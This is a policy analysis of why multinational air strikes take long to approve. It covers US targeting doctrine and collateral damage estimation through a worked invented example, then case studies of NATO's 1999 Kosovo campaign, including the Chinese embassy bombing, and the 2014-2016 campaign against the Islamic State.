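# Approval delays in multinational air strikes and what automated vetting could change

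## How a coalition strike is prepared, checked and approved

An air strike by a military coalition usually involves several governments. One supplies most of the intelligence, another the aircraft, a third the airfield, and the bomb may fall on the territory of a fourth. Each has some reason to review a proposed target before it is attacked, and these reviews delay the strike. In the US-led coalition's war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014, a planned target took four to six weeks on average to approve. Officers reported that different staffs repeated the same intelligence review, choice of weapon and estimate of civilian harm several times. Some people want software, including artificial intelligence, to do part of the checking. Others would rather let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, or merge the reviews. Still others think the delay protects civilians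 and should stay.

Judging between them requires some knowledge of the review chain, meaning all the bodies that must check or approve a strike, in order. This section starts with American procedure because the United States led the campaign against the Islamic State and provided most of the intelligence for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, give a full public account of that procedure in *Joint Publication 3-60* (28 September 2018). They now restrict web access to their current doctrine to holders of a Pentagon access card, according to their *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* (March 2025). A later edition may therefore differ in detail, though Smith, in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, still worked from the 2018 text in the winter of 2025. NATO has its own targeting manual, which the United States accepted with a reservation: it defines a "target" more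 narrowly than the alliance does, and it may follow American doctrine even in a NATO operation.

### From a suspicion to a validated target

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a coalition headquarters believes that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse in a town. The warehouse stands between a workshop and a small block of flats.

The American targeting cycle has six phases. In phase one, the commander sets objectives and priorities, such as cutting the group's supply of rockets. In phase two, staffs develop and rank targets, and in phase three they work out which weapons or other means would deal with each. In phase four, the commander decides what to strike and assigns forces. Aircrews plan and fly the mission in phase five, and in phase six analysts assess the damage and advise on whether to attack again. The phases overlap a good deal in practice, and the Joint Chiefs do not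 require a strict sequence.

Most of the checking happens in phases two and three. The analyst nominates the warehouse and opens an electronic folder on it, called the target package. The folder records what the building is, where it is and what the evidence is. Later it also covers which weapon would suit the target and what harm to expect. The work includes asking whether the warehouse matters, because destroying it gains little if the group has reserves elsewhere or could move its stock in a night. Once the folder meets a minimum standard of detail, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

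The next step may be vetting, in which intelligence staffs check whether the information behind a target is accurate. Under the 2018 doctrine vetting is optional, and commanders ask for it when a target carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may serve civilians as well as fighters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the intelligence agencies and leave them less time for the risky cases. An agency can warn the commander that a target may have been misidentified, but it cannot veto the strike.

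In a separate step called validation, a board or similar body checks that striking the target is lawful, permitted by the rules of engagement and useful to the campaign. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how it may use weapons, and are often stricter than the law. A military lawyer (a judge advocate in American usage) advises on the law of war, the rules of engagement and any agreement with the country where the warehouse stands, but the commander makes the decision.

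Staffs also check the target against two lists. The no-strike list contains hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship and other protected sites. A site can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes, and a senior commander may then approve an attack on it. The restricted list contains lawful targets with conditions attached, such as "only at night" or "leave the bridge standing".

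A warehouse that has been validated as a target still needs aircraft assigned to it. Staffs merge the commands' nominations into one ranked list and draw a line where they expect the available aircraft to run out. A target below the line may not be struck even if it has been fully checked.

### Choosing the weapon and estimating the harm

Weaponeering means choosing the weapon, fuse and aim point that will achieve the wanted damage. It formally belongs to phase three, but specialists also do it in phase two while finishing the folder. They use models that take as inputs the building's size and hardness, the bomb's angle of fall and the desired probability of damage. They normally offer several solutions, ranked by effectiveness.

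Every solution then needs a collateral damage estimate (CDE), a standard procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian buildings. The result determines who may approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is a public edition of the rules. A newer edition dates from 31 July 2024, according to the syllabus for a CDE training course (Joint Chiefs of Staff, August 2026). The course lasts five days, or about 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

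The estimate starts from the weapon's collateral effects radius, roughly the distance within which its blast and fragments could harm people or buildings outside the target. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) describes a system built to hold the risk of collateral damage below 10 per cent, and below 1 per cent where critical infrastructure is at stake. The analyst looks for civilian buildings inside the radius, and if there are none, the estimate is complete. Otherwise, the analyst goes up a level and tries more careful means of keeping the buildings outside the radius.

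| Level | Name in the 2015 edition | What it adds | The warehouse (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial analysis | Distance from the target to civilian buildings | Workshop and flats both inside the radius |
| 2 | Precision-guided munitions general analysis | The smaller radius of guided weapons | Both still inside |
| 3 | Weaponeering analysis | A particular warhead and fuse | Workshop and half the flats inside |
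| 4 | Refined analysis | Shielding by structures in between | A concrete wall shelters some of the flats |
| 5 | Casualty analysis | The expected number of civilian casualties | 7 by day, 2 by night |

Writers in the online law and security journal Just Security, who had served in military operations, explain the usual techniques. A delayed fuse lets the bomb go off inside the building, so that its walls contain part of the blast. The aircraft can attack from a direction that throws the fragments away from the flats. The aim point can also move to the far end of the warehouse, though the strike then destroys less of it.

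Level 5 is arithmetic. The analyst takes the floor area still exposed, multiplies it by the number of people whom a table gives for that kind of building at that hour, and multiplies again by the share of those people whom the weapon would probably kill or injure:

*expected casualties = exposed area × people per unit of area × share harmed*

The real density tables come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but the numbers here are made up. Suppose 400 square metres of the workshop and 300 square metres of the flats remain exposed. By day, the workshop holds 8 people per 100 square metres and the flats hold 1, for a total of 32 + 3 = 35 people. By night, the workshop is empty and the flats hold 3 per 100 square metres, for a total of 9. If the bomb harms one exposed person in five, the estimate is 7 casualties by day and about 2 (1.8) by night.

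Analysts replace the table's figures when they have better information. Suppose a drone crew finds that 30 people who have fled fighting elsewhere now sleep in the workshop. The night figure becomes (30 + 9) × 0.2 = 7.8, and the case for striking at night no longer holds. Civilians inside the target also count. If a flour merchant rents the front of the warehouse, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the analyst to include the merchant's staff in the estimate, regardless of what the rules of engagement allow.

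### What the estimate leaves out

Just Security notes that Human Rights Watch, a critic of air campaigns, has called the method the US military's best means of minimising civilian casualties. But the method only estimates how much harm a given weapon will do around a given building, assuming the building is what the package describes.

It does not cover secondary explosions, as two Dutch military lawyers point out in the Lieber Institute's *Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations* (2023). That is a large omission for a warehouse full of rockets, because the rockets may cause a bigger blast than the bomb, and the radius on the analyst's screen covers only the bomb's blast.

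The damage calculation also cannot correct a mistake about the target. In the 2015 revision, the Joint Chiefs reworded the method's opening question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the damage analyst's job. If everyone in the chain believes that a family home is a headquarters, the analyst has no reason to treat the family as civilians. In September 2015, for example, Dutch F-16s bombed a home in Mosul that the coalition had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters.

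The density tables are also averages, so they don't account for a chance passer-by. The predictions may also run too high or too low overall. Defense Daily, a trade publication, carried the argument that comparing them with actual results could correct errors in both directions. Commanders would have more freedom to strike where the model had exaggerated the danger, and civilians would be better protected where it had understated it.

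Experienced officers sometimes overrule the estimate. The Lieber Institute paper describes a planned Dutch strike for which the software showed a risk to an important structure nearby. The senior Dutch officer judged that obstacles in front of the structure would absorb the blast. The aircraft struck, and the structure survived. The paper presents this as a lesson in the value of human judgement, but it is a single case that ended well, and a confident officer who was wrong would have sounded much the same before the strike.

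### Who may say yes

"Target engagement authority" means both the power to approve a strike and the officer who holds it. The casualty estimate helps determine how senior that officer must be. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two civilian deaths might move the decision from a dedicated targeting team to a one-star general. For the warehouse, suppose a colonel may approve strikes with no expected casualties, a one-star general may approve up to five, and anything above that goes to a two-star general. The night strike, with an estimate of 2, needs the one-star. The day strike, with an estimate of 7, needs the two-star, who has less time available. Staffs therefore have two reasons to prefer the night strike, since it should cause fewer casualties and be easier to get approved.

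The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commanders to refer a target to political leaders, either the Secretary of Defense or the President, when the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre of war. They add that the decision can't rest on a numerical estimate alone, because someone still has to weigh the harm against the military gain.

American rules of engagement used to state a casualty cut-off figure openly for each operation. The Pentagon has since removed the term from its doctrine, although approval levels still depend on how many casualties the rules tolerate. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a figure, nothing forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable before a campaign starts. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the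 method. This is a fair defence of how it estimates casualties, but it doesn't address Holewinski's complaint about the missing limit.

In a coalition the American general's signature is seldom enough. The other participants rest their claims on different grounds.

The coalition headquarters has a say in strikes because it commands the operation. In the campaign against the Islamic State, it worked partly through strike cells, which are command posts where intelligence, legal and weapons staff sit with an approving officer. In 2017, Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US forces, reported from a strike cell in an airport terminal in Irbil, northern Iraq.

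The embassy's interest is political, because the ambassador has to deal with the host government after a strike. American doctrine calls for special care with targets that could have diplomatic repercussions. Embassies also have useful information, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask the State Department and coalition partners to report where their people work so that those places can be put on the no-strike list.

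The host government can object because the target is on its territory. A coalition general told Stars and Stripes that the Iraqi government had to approve every strike in Iraq.

Each state is responsible for what its pilots do, under its own law and rules of engagement. When the coalition asked the Netherlands to carry out a strike, whether planned or urgent, the Dutch made their own assessment of whether the target was a military objective and whether the harm would be proportionate. A state may also have its own manual for estimating collateral damage, such as *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre.

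The state whose bases the aircraft use has a claim much like the host government's. The bases are on its territory, so it can set conditions on flights that leave from them.

A red card is a coalition member's right to refuse a strike by its own forces or, in some arrangements, from its territory. If the Dutch refuse to strike the warehouse, the headquarters can still offer the target to another air force, but this adds some days and requires a new national review. If a host government refuses and the coalition needs its consent, no member can carry out the strike.

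How much these national reviews add depends on what the reviewers can see. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared intelligence most fully with one another. Other members often received only what the mission seemed to require. France used to compare what it received with reports from its own intelligence services. The Netherlands lacked the means to do that and had to rely on what the coalition supplied, according to a Lieber Institute analysis. A Dutch lawyer could still test the reasoning and the proportionality, but could not check whether there were rockets in the warehouse. Two national approvals may therefore rest on the same piece of evidence, and adding more reviews will not necessarily reveal an error in it.

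### Planned and urgent targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target, which staffs plan in advance and approve through the full review process. If a drone crew sees men loading rockets onto a lorry behind it, the lorry is a dynamic target, meaning that someone found or approved it too late for the planned process and staffs must handle it in minutes or hours. The same object can fall into either category, depending on timing. On-call targets are a mix of the two, since planners prepare them in full but wait for the right moment to strike.

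For the lorry, the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly where and what it is. "Target" combines nearly everything described above, including validation, weaponeering, a damage estimate and approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care as with a planned target but accept less detail. A pilot or a controller on the ground may make a quick "field" estimate of the damage, and a commander nearer the front may approve the strike. If the drone loses sight of the lorry, the crew must identify it again before anyone fires.

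Stars and Stripes reported in 2017 that most coalition strikes were dynamic, so the average of four to six weeks applied to only a minority of them. A study by the research institute RAND, cited by Waldman and Paradis, found that dynamic and self-defence strikes often lacked an intelligence package, planned weaponeering and a CDE. Self-defence strikes, which a unit may call for when it faces an attack or clear hostile intent, can bypass even the shortened procedure.

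### Working, waiting and starting again

Waldman and Paradis read the American manual as assuming that choosing and vetting a deliberate target takes up to ten days, and usually at least 24 hours. When a package takes six weeks, reviewers work on it for only part of that time. Hands-on time is the time a reviewer spends working on the package, and waiting time is the time the package spends waiting for a reviewer, a meeting, more surveillance or a government's consent. For the warehouse, the breakdown might look like this, again with invented figures.

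| Step | Hands-on time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Building the package | 15 hours | 4 days for a drone to become free |
| Vetting | 3 hours | 3 days in an agency's queue |
| Weaponeering and CDE | 4 hours | 1 day for a trained analyst |
| Legal advice and validation | 2 hours | 3 days until the board meets |
| Host government and flying state | 2 hours | 4 days for replies |
| Total | 26 hours | 15 days |

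A tool that halved every figure in the middle column would save 13 hours out of more than two weeks. Running two of the waits at the same time, which the doctrine permits, could save days. Real packages will differ, and faster vetting also shortens some waits by reducing an agency's queue. But an average approval time alone does not show how much of the delay was work and how much was waiting.

Delays also create more work because intelligence expires. The information in a deliberate package is good only for a certain period, according to the Lieber Institute paper. If the strike has not happened by then, the intelligence cell must verify the target and the likely collateral damage again. American rules are similar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the imagery behind a damage estimate to be no more than 90 days old at the time of the strike, though a commander may extend that to 180 days if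 nothing suggests that the civilian surroundings have changed. Intelligence agencies should also get another chance to raise concerns if much time has passed since validation.

Suppose the drone footage of the warehouse counts as current for ten days. The crew obtained it on day four, and the waits that follow add up to eleven days, so it is out of date before the last government replies. Someone must then request the drone and wait for it again. If the new footage shows 30 people sleeping in the workshop, the night estimate rises from 2 to 8, the one-star general can no longer approve the strike, and the package joins the queue for the two-star general.

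## Kosovo, 1999: targets approved by allied capitals

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian violence against the Albanian population of Kosovo, a province of Serbia. It expected two days of air strikes, and its 19 members approved only about 50 targets in advance, most of them air defences and none in downtown Belgrade. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, did not give in. The campaign, Operation Allied Force, lasted 78 days, and the allies had to approve hundreds more targets during it. These figures come from *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a review by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

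### Who had to agree

The military part of the review chain ran through England, Belgium, Germany and Italy, according to RAND's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*. Analysts at an American intelligence centre in England collected the latest information each day. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at US European Command in Stuttgart built the target packages and assessed each target's value and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers checked the packages against the law of war. A target board then sent its recommendations to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who sent his own to General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander. Clark reviewed every target personally. Approved targets went back to Ellis, whose staffs in Germany and on a ship in the Mediterranean chose the aim points and weapons. American or NATO political authorities could still withdraw a target after that.

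Political approval depended on the kind of target. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short recalled that he could attack tanks and other mobile targets whenever he thought it appropriate. Fixed targets, he said, needed approval from the White House, Downing Street, Paris, Rome and Berlin. RAND, however, reports that after the first week only Britain, France and the United States reviewed individual aim points, while the other allies voted on new categories of target. Short may have included Italy and Germany because they took part in those votes.

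| Target | Who had to agree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile targets, such as tanks | The air commander | Short |
| Fixed military targets with fewer than 20 expected civilian casualties | The commanding general, but only from later in the campaign | GAO |
| Politically important targets, or targets near civilians | Washington, London and Paris could each demand a review | RAND |
| Targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics | Paris insisted on a review | RAND |
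| A new category of target | All 19 members | RAND |

The United States ran a national process alongside NATO's. US European Command assigned the missions for B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and for cruise missiles. The Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these sorties from the allies because it feared leaks and wanted to keep control of weapons that only America had. Allies could review a target in the national process only if it was politically important or close to civilians. The arrangement produced two sets of flight orders a day, and American aircraft sometimes appeared on NATO's radar screens where controllers did not expect them. Short had to keep asking allied leaders to trust him about what those aircraft were doing.

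### How long approval took

Reviews above the commanding general often added two weeks, according to GAO. It cites a Center for Naval Analysis count in which 495 of the 778 fixed targets the general had approved, about 64 per cent, also needed higher approval. More than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended.

The figures don't show how many of those 150 a government would have refused. The best-known figure for refusals also includes missions stopped by weather. NATO officials said that weather and "other considerations" had stopped up to half of the proposed missions in the first week, and RAND adds that in many cases the other consideration was an ally's refusal to approve a target. Nobody seems to have published separate figures for weather and refusals. The evidence therefore shows that approval was slow, but not how much of the delay came from vetoes.

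### Why targets waited

Some targets waited because the analysis behind them was unfinished. NATO had expected a short war and did not have a smoothly running system for developing and reviewing targets until late April, a month into the bombing. The American task force that oversaw targeting started without its own intelligence and planning sections, and most of its staff came from a peacetime naval headquarters. Smith attributes part of the delay in NATO's approvals to this. The target list grew from 250 in the first plan to 976, but there were too few trained analysts, and nobody had studied beforehand how best to weaken the Yugoslav armed forces. Staffs then struggled to explain why a strike was militarily necessary, so governments had reason to question those targets before approving them.

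The coalition also passed over many targets because it overestimated the risk to civilians. Smith reports two explanations: an unproven method of estimating the harm, and American fear of losing support at home or among the allies. If the first is right, some of this caution did not protect anyone.

In other cases, planners assigned missions before politicians had approved them, then cancelled them at the last minute if approval didn't come. Some aircraft turned back in mid-flight. Clark later recalled ringing NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, with pleas such as "I need 183", meaning target number 183. Approval could also be partial. One official told GAO that planners had submitted several targets at an oil refinery to stop its production, but received permission for only some of them. The strike went ahead and left part of the refinery working.

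Allies also had real objections to some targets because they worried about punishing Yugoslav civilians, the cost of rebuilding the country and public opinion at home. Bridges, power grids and fuel stores were largely off limits until the politics shifted. Faster analysis or better communications would not have secured approval for a target that a government did not want to hit.

Clark was part of the review chain, which sometimes made it impossible to tell which of these was the cause. In video conferences he went through the target list item by item, questioned aim points ("Isn't that an apartment building?") and called off attacks already in progress. Participants could not tell whether he was passing on political pressure or using it to get his own way. Clark wrote in his memoirs that he had gone further into the details than he would have liked, to make the attacks on Serbian ground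 forces more effective. Short wanted to bomb Belgrade, while Clark gave priority to attacking Yugoslav troops in Kosovo. This dispute over strategy between two American generals may have caused at least some of what airmen blamed on the alliance.

Decisions left to the military could also be slow. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter of the RAND history, describes air-defence radars and missiles that appeared only briefly. Crews needed permission from the air operations centre to attack them, and many chances had passed by the time it came.

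### The commanders' complaint and the reply to it

Short thought the gradual campaign went against all his professional instincts. He wanted to pressure Milošević and the people around him quickly, and he saw little point in chasing dispersed troops without an allied army on the ground to force them into the open. Many of the officers GAO interviewed agreed. Some senior officials estimated that the political limits made the war last two to three times as long. They also thought the slow pace had caused more damage to Yugoslavia and exposed pilots to air defences for longer.

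GAO interviewed more than 50 leaders of the campaign, so the complaint did not come from just one general. But the estimates depend on a belief about how Milošević would have reacted to heavier bombing, and most of the people who held that belief were American officers who had already wanted heavier bombing.

Defenders of the vetoes reply that without them the campaign might never have happened. RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, a study of the European contribution, concludes that politics within the alliance both made the operation possible and slowed it. The United States supplied most of the aircraft but depended on its allies for bases and for permission to cross their airspace. Some senior American officials doubted that the bombing would have begun if certain members had expected it to last almost three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* records that the Greek government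 kept up its political support despite strong opposition at home. Support was weak in Washington too, where the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a resolution authorising the air operations.

The officers were in effect comparing the real campaign with one nobody had offered them, in which 19 governments supplied the same bases and unity but let the generals choose the targets. Still, this reply covers only part of the complaint. It justifies asking France about Montenegro and may justify keeping Belgrade off the first list, but not going a month without a working target system or approving only half of a refinery. NATO could have fixed those two problems without taking away any government's veto.

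### How the Chinese embassy became a target

On the night of 7 May 1999 an American B-2 dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The crew had orders to hit a building about 300 metres away, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military.

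President Clinton sent a diplomat, Pickering, to Beijing, where he told the Chinese government that the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was a mistake (Pickering 1999, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*). Five weeks later the director of the CIA (Tenet 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*) and the deputy defence secretary (Hamre 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*) gave Congress much the same account. Many people in China believed that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose, but Pickering said that investigators had found no evidence of this. All three men worked for the government that dropped the bombs, and Hamre told the committee that he was using the same evidence as Pickering, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their account is at least detailed, and it is embarrassing to them.

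The CIA began considering the directorate in March, when military commanders were looking for more targets. It was the only target the agency picked in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The agency had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None marked the directorate or showed the embassy where it then stood.

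The officer then borrowed a technique that soldiers use to find their rough position in the field. The officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from three buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east (two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters), and assumed that a house number on a known street lay on the same line as that number on Bulevar Umetnosti. This works only if parallel streets are numbered in step, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. In this part of Belgrade they weren't, and the lines led to the embassy.

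### How the package passed every review

At three CIA meetings about the package, no one explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The package went forward with no warning that the location was an estimate. The agency sent it to the Pentagon and to its own representative at European Command at the same time, which added to the confusion. Other intelligence agencies in Washington should have examined it before it went for approval but never did. European Command and the Pentagon's Joint Staff did review it, but both took the location as settled.

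They had several ways of catching the error:

| Check | What reviewers did | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Compared the package with an entry in a target database | The comparison was circular and never went back to the street address |
| No-strike list | Looked for embassies and other protected sites nearby | It still had the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, some four miles away |
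| Satellite images | Looked for flags, seals and other markings | None were visible from above |
| Harm to civilians | Looked at the surroundings and chose a safer hour | Everyone took the building itself for an office of the directorate |
| Final approval | Asked about legality, military value and likely damage | Approvers did not normally ask how analysts had located a target |

There were people in the embassy when it was attacked. Hamre, testifying beside Tenet, said that the planners who estimated the harm to civilians had noticed a sports facility nearby and set the attack for midnight so that the facility would be empty.

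The no-strike list should have caught the error, since it did not depend on where the directorate was. Pickering and Tenet both acknowledged that one correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. But the staffs who kept the databases had not built them independently, and had copied the embassy's old address from one to the next. Checking a second database therefore only repeated the first check. A computer making the same comparisons would also have cleared the target, in less time.

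The correct address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 US intelligence report also contained it, but nobody had copied it into the databases. Tenet said that analysts built these databases to catalogue targets, with places to avoid a lower priority, and that updating them was often the first job cut when money or staff ran short.

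The closest thing to an independent check came from a CIA officer who did not work on targeting. He heard of the package by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he called the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that supported him. He was away on training on 6 and 7 May. When he returned on the afternoon of the 7th, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. He called Naples again and, unable to reach the same person, told someone else, but the B-2 was already on its way. The officers in Europe thought he meant that the building belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target, even if it wasn't the headquarters.

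About three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike on the Chinese embassy. In that time the target went through several reviews, and one man nearly stopped the strike because of something he remembered. More time might have saved the embassy, but only because he happened to be checking the target. Everyone else in the chain would have kept using the same databases.

The accounts describe reviews only by American staffs, although the target was on the list for a NATO campaign. Pickering said diplomats from other NATO countries must have visited the embassy too. A review in London or Paris could have caught the error if staff there had asked the foreign ministry as well as reading the American package.

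Hamre counted 30 cases of unintended damage among more than 900 targets, and this was the only one he knew of in which staffs had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. He suggested that target packages should state how the analyst had found the location, with a stricter standard for city offices than for refineries, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The Joint Staff would also have to examine every package that came from Washington. Tenet told Congress that he wanted new information to enter the databases automatically rather than by hand. He also wanted people who knew the city to confirm what a target was from its picture. He said that even the best technology would still fail occasionally without them.

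## Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2016: weeks to approve a planned target

The Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, and Iraq's government asked the United States for air strikes. President Obama authorised the first ones on 7 August, to protect Americans in the northern city of Irbil and to help the Yazidis, a religious minority the group had trapped on a mountain. The campaign that followed, Operation Inherent Resolve, relied on foreign bases, as the war over Kosovo had. Iraq's government, as host, also wanted a say in each strike.

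The need for a host country's permission became a problem on the first night, 8 August. A B-1 bomber at Al Udeid air base in Qatar was about to leave for Afghanistan when its crew received orders to fly to northern Iraq instead. The crew had no planned targets, so they searched the area with the aircraft's targeting camera and found an Islamic State artillery position, which staff then validated. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), a history that RAND wrote for the US Air Force, reports that the crew could not get authority to bomb it because nobody had consulted the government of Qatar. They passed the target to two F/A-18 fighters from an American aircraft carrier, which counts as sovereign territory and needs no host's permission. The fighters bombed the position and silenced a gun that had been shelling Kurdish forces.

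Qatar had agreed to non-lethal flights over Iraq, but the Americans had never asked about combat missions. It gave permission soon afterwards. The crew already had a valid target, so faster target analysis would not have helped them, but a request to Qatar before takeoff would have.

### The review chain

General Lloyd Austin, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), approved the first strikes himself. CENTCOM is the American headquarters for the Middle East, based in Tampa, Florida. After the first strikes, only Lieutenant General James Terry, who ran the campaign from Kuwait, could approve a strike. In the autumn of 2014 the power passed to the one-star generals in charge of the strike cells, according to Tarini and colleagues, who interviewed Terry.

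Benjamin Lambeth, an air power analyst who spent 37 years at RAND, gives a later date in *Gradualism to a Fault* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). He writes that until September 2015 only a four-star general in Florida could approve a strike that might cause significant civilian casualties. Both dates may be right. CENTCOM had set the casualty cut-off at zero, so any strike that might kill a civilian had to go to a more senior officer. From 2014 onwards, the one-star generals may have approved strikes expected to kill no civilians, while the harder cases still went to the four-star general.

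CENTCOM's staff also vetted targets early in the war, from nearly 7,000 miles away. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020), a study by a US Air Force reserve officer at the Air War College, a school for senior officers, gives that figure. The delay came from waiting for a second staff to review each target package. The distance probably mattered little, since the packages travel electronically.

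Major General Dana Pittard, who commanded the land forces in Iraq in 2014, later wrote a memoir with Wes Bryant, a sergeant who had helped direct the air strikes. Beckett quotes Pittard's complaint that the embassy in Baghdad, the State Department, the Pentagon and several intelligence agencies "bombarded" him with anxious calls for updates and reassurance before he could approve a strike. Some of these callers may have had no formal vote, but Pittard still had to reassure them before he could act.

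Iraqi or Kurdish officers sat in a separate part of each strike cell and had to approve every bomb dropped in Iraq. The cell in Irbil covered the Kurdish region and the one in Baghdad covered the rest of the country. After the cell's staff examined a target, the American general and the Iraqi or Kurdish officer both had to agree that it was valid. The coalition could hardly drop this check to save time. Tarini and colleagues record that Iraq told the United Nations in September 2014 that it welcomed military help but insisted on its sovereignty and on making its own decisions.

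Partner governments reviewed strikes by their own aircraft, and some limited where those aircraft could go. The coalition's Arab members would bomb only in Syria because of old disputes with the Iraqi government, so planners had fewer countries to ask when they wanted another air force to strike a target in Iraq.

A colonel told Beckett that in about 2016 a target still passed through at least seven entities during vetting. Beckett does not list them, but the sources mention seven: the intelligence agencies, the embassy with the State Department, CENTCOM, the task force in Kuwait, the strike cell, the Iraqi or Kurdish officers, and the country supplying the aircraft. The colonel may have counted differently.

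### How long approval took

The best-known figure, from a Military Times report in September 2016, is that planned targets took four to six weeks on average to approve. The report followed a journalist's visit to the air command centre in Qatar. A senior officer could approve a dynamic target in minutes, and dynamic targets made up 85 per cent of strikes. Other accounts give different times for different parts of the process.

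| What took the time | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate target, 2016 | Four to six weeks on average | Military Times |
| Generating a deliberate target, early in the war | Typically three to six weeks | Tarini and colleagues |
| CENTCOM's approval of the weaponeering alone | "Weeks" | An officer interviewed by Beckett |
| Coordination with US agencies and the Iraqis, per target | Several days | An air force general quoted by Beckett |
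| A dynamic target, 2014 to 2015 | Often more than 30 minutes, sometimes hours | Pilots cited by Tarini and colleagues |
| A dynamic target in Kobani, Syria | Minutes | The air commander, cited by Tarini and colleagues |
| A dynamic target, 2016 | Minutes, if a senior officer signed | Military Times |

The two figures for planned targets are close, but they may not measure the same thing. Military Times describes the time as approval. Tarini and colleagues describe it as the time needed to generate a target, and attribute it to the intelligence requirements, which usually included a set number of hours of uninterrupted drone video to reduce the risk to civilians. If they are right, much of the wait for "approval" was spent watching a building by drone or trying to get a drone. Either way, the process took far longer than the ten days that, by Waldman and Paradis's reading, the American manual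 allows.

The journalist watched one of the quick approvals. Major General Jay Silveria looked at photographs of a small oil well and collection pool in the Syrian desert while a targeting officer told him that no civilians were nearby and that two A-10 attack aircraft could get there soon. Silveria asked a military lawyer whether he had any concerns, heard none and approved the strike, and the aircraft destroyed the well. An oil well stays in place, so planners could have put it through the deliberate process instead. The case was easy, but it suggests that the decision itself could be quick once the evidence had been presented.

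The Islamic State attacked Kobani, a Syrian town on the Turkish border, in the autumn of 2014, and the coalition struck there 887 times in four months. Lieutenant General John Hesterman, the air commander, said that approval took minutes there, whereas in Iraq it often took hours. Strikes in Syria did not need clearance from a host government, and Tarini and colleagues say that this sped them up. But Kobani was also easier in other ways. The front line was clear, tens of thousands of residents had fled to Turkey, the fighters had massed in the open, and staff in the strike cell had three or four drone feeds of the one town. So the comparison can't show how many minutes Iraqi clearance added. It also covers only dynamic strikes, not the planned targets that took weeks to approve.

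### Five officers' account of the delay

Beckett interviewed five officers who had worked with the process and compared their answers with Pittard's memoir and a draft of Lambeth's book. Four of the five agreed that deliberate targeting had been too slow, and the fifth disagreed.

Colonel Shanon Mosakowski, who ran the task force's ground and air fires, was the source for the seven entities, the vetting in Florida and the delays from partner nations. Colonel Thomas Bolen, who coordinated fire support for a division, said that separate bodies each repeated the intelligence review, the weaponeering and the collateral damage estimate. Because the two men worked at different levels of the chain, the account of repeated work is more credible than a complaint by one headquarters about another would be.

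Major General Andrew Croft said that officers could not get CENTCOM's approval of weaponeering for weeks, the most specific complaint in *Flawed Jointness in the War Against the So-Called Islamic State* (Lambeth, 2021). According to the study, Croft served in the campaign's final phase, so his complaint may not describe the early war. If he was describing his own tour, CENTCOM was still slow to approve weaponeering after commanders had begun to delegate other decisions.

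Beckett found three causes:

- **Too few analysts.** Major General Chad Franks said that the intelligence staff could not keep up with the data coming in. Croft added that they struggled to combine it, and a strike cell might have four or five video feeds to follow as well as intercepted messages and reports from informants. One officer did not see intelligence as a bottleneck. He had supported the battle for Mosul, the coalition's main effort at the time.
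- **Too few surveillance aircraft.** Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Gomlak, a special operations officer, said that generals regularly had to sit down together to settle who got them. The officers who had worked on Syria reported a shortage. Those who had worked on Iraq did not, because Mosul had first call on the aircraft.
- **Redundant vetting.** Beckett based this on the evidence from Mosakowski and Bolen and on an air force general's remark that each target took days of coordination with US agencies and the Iraqis.

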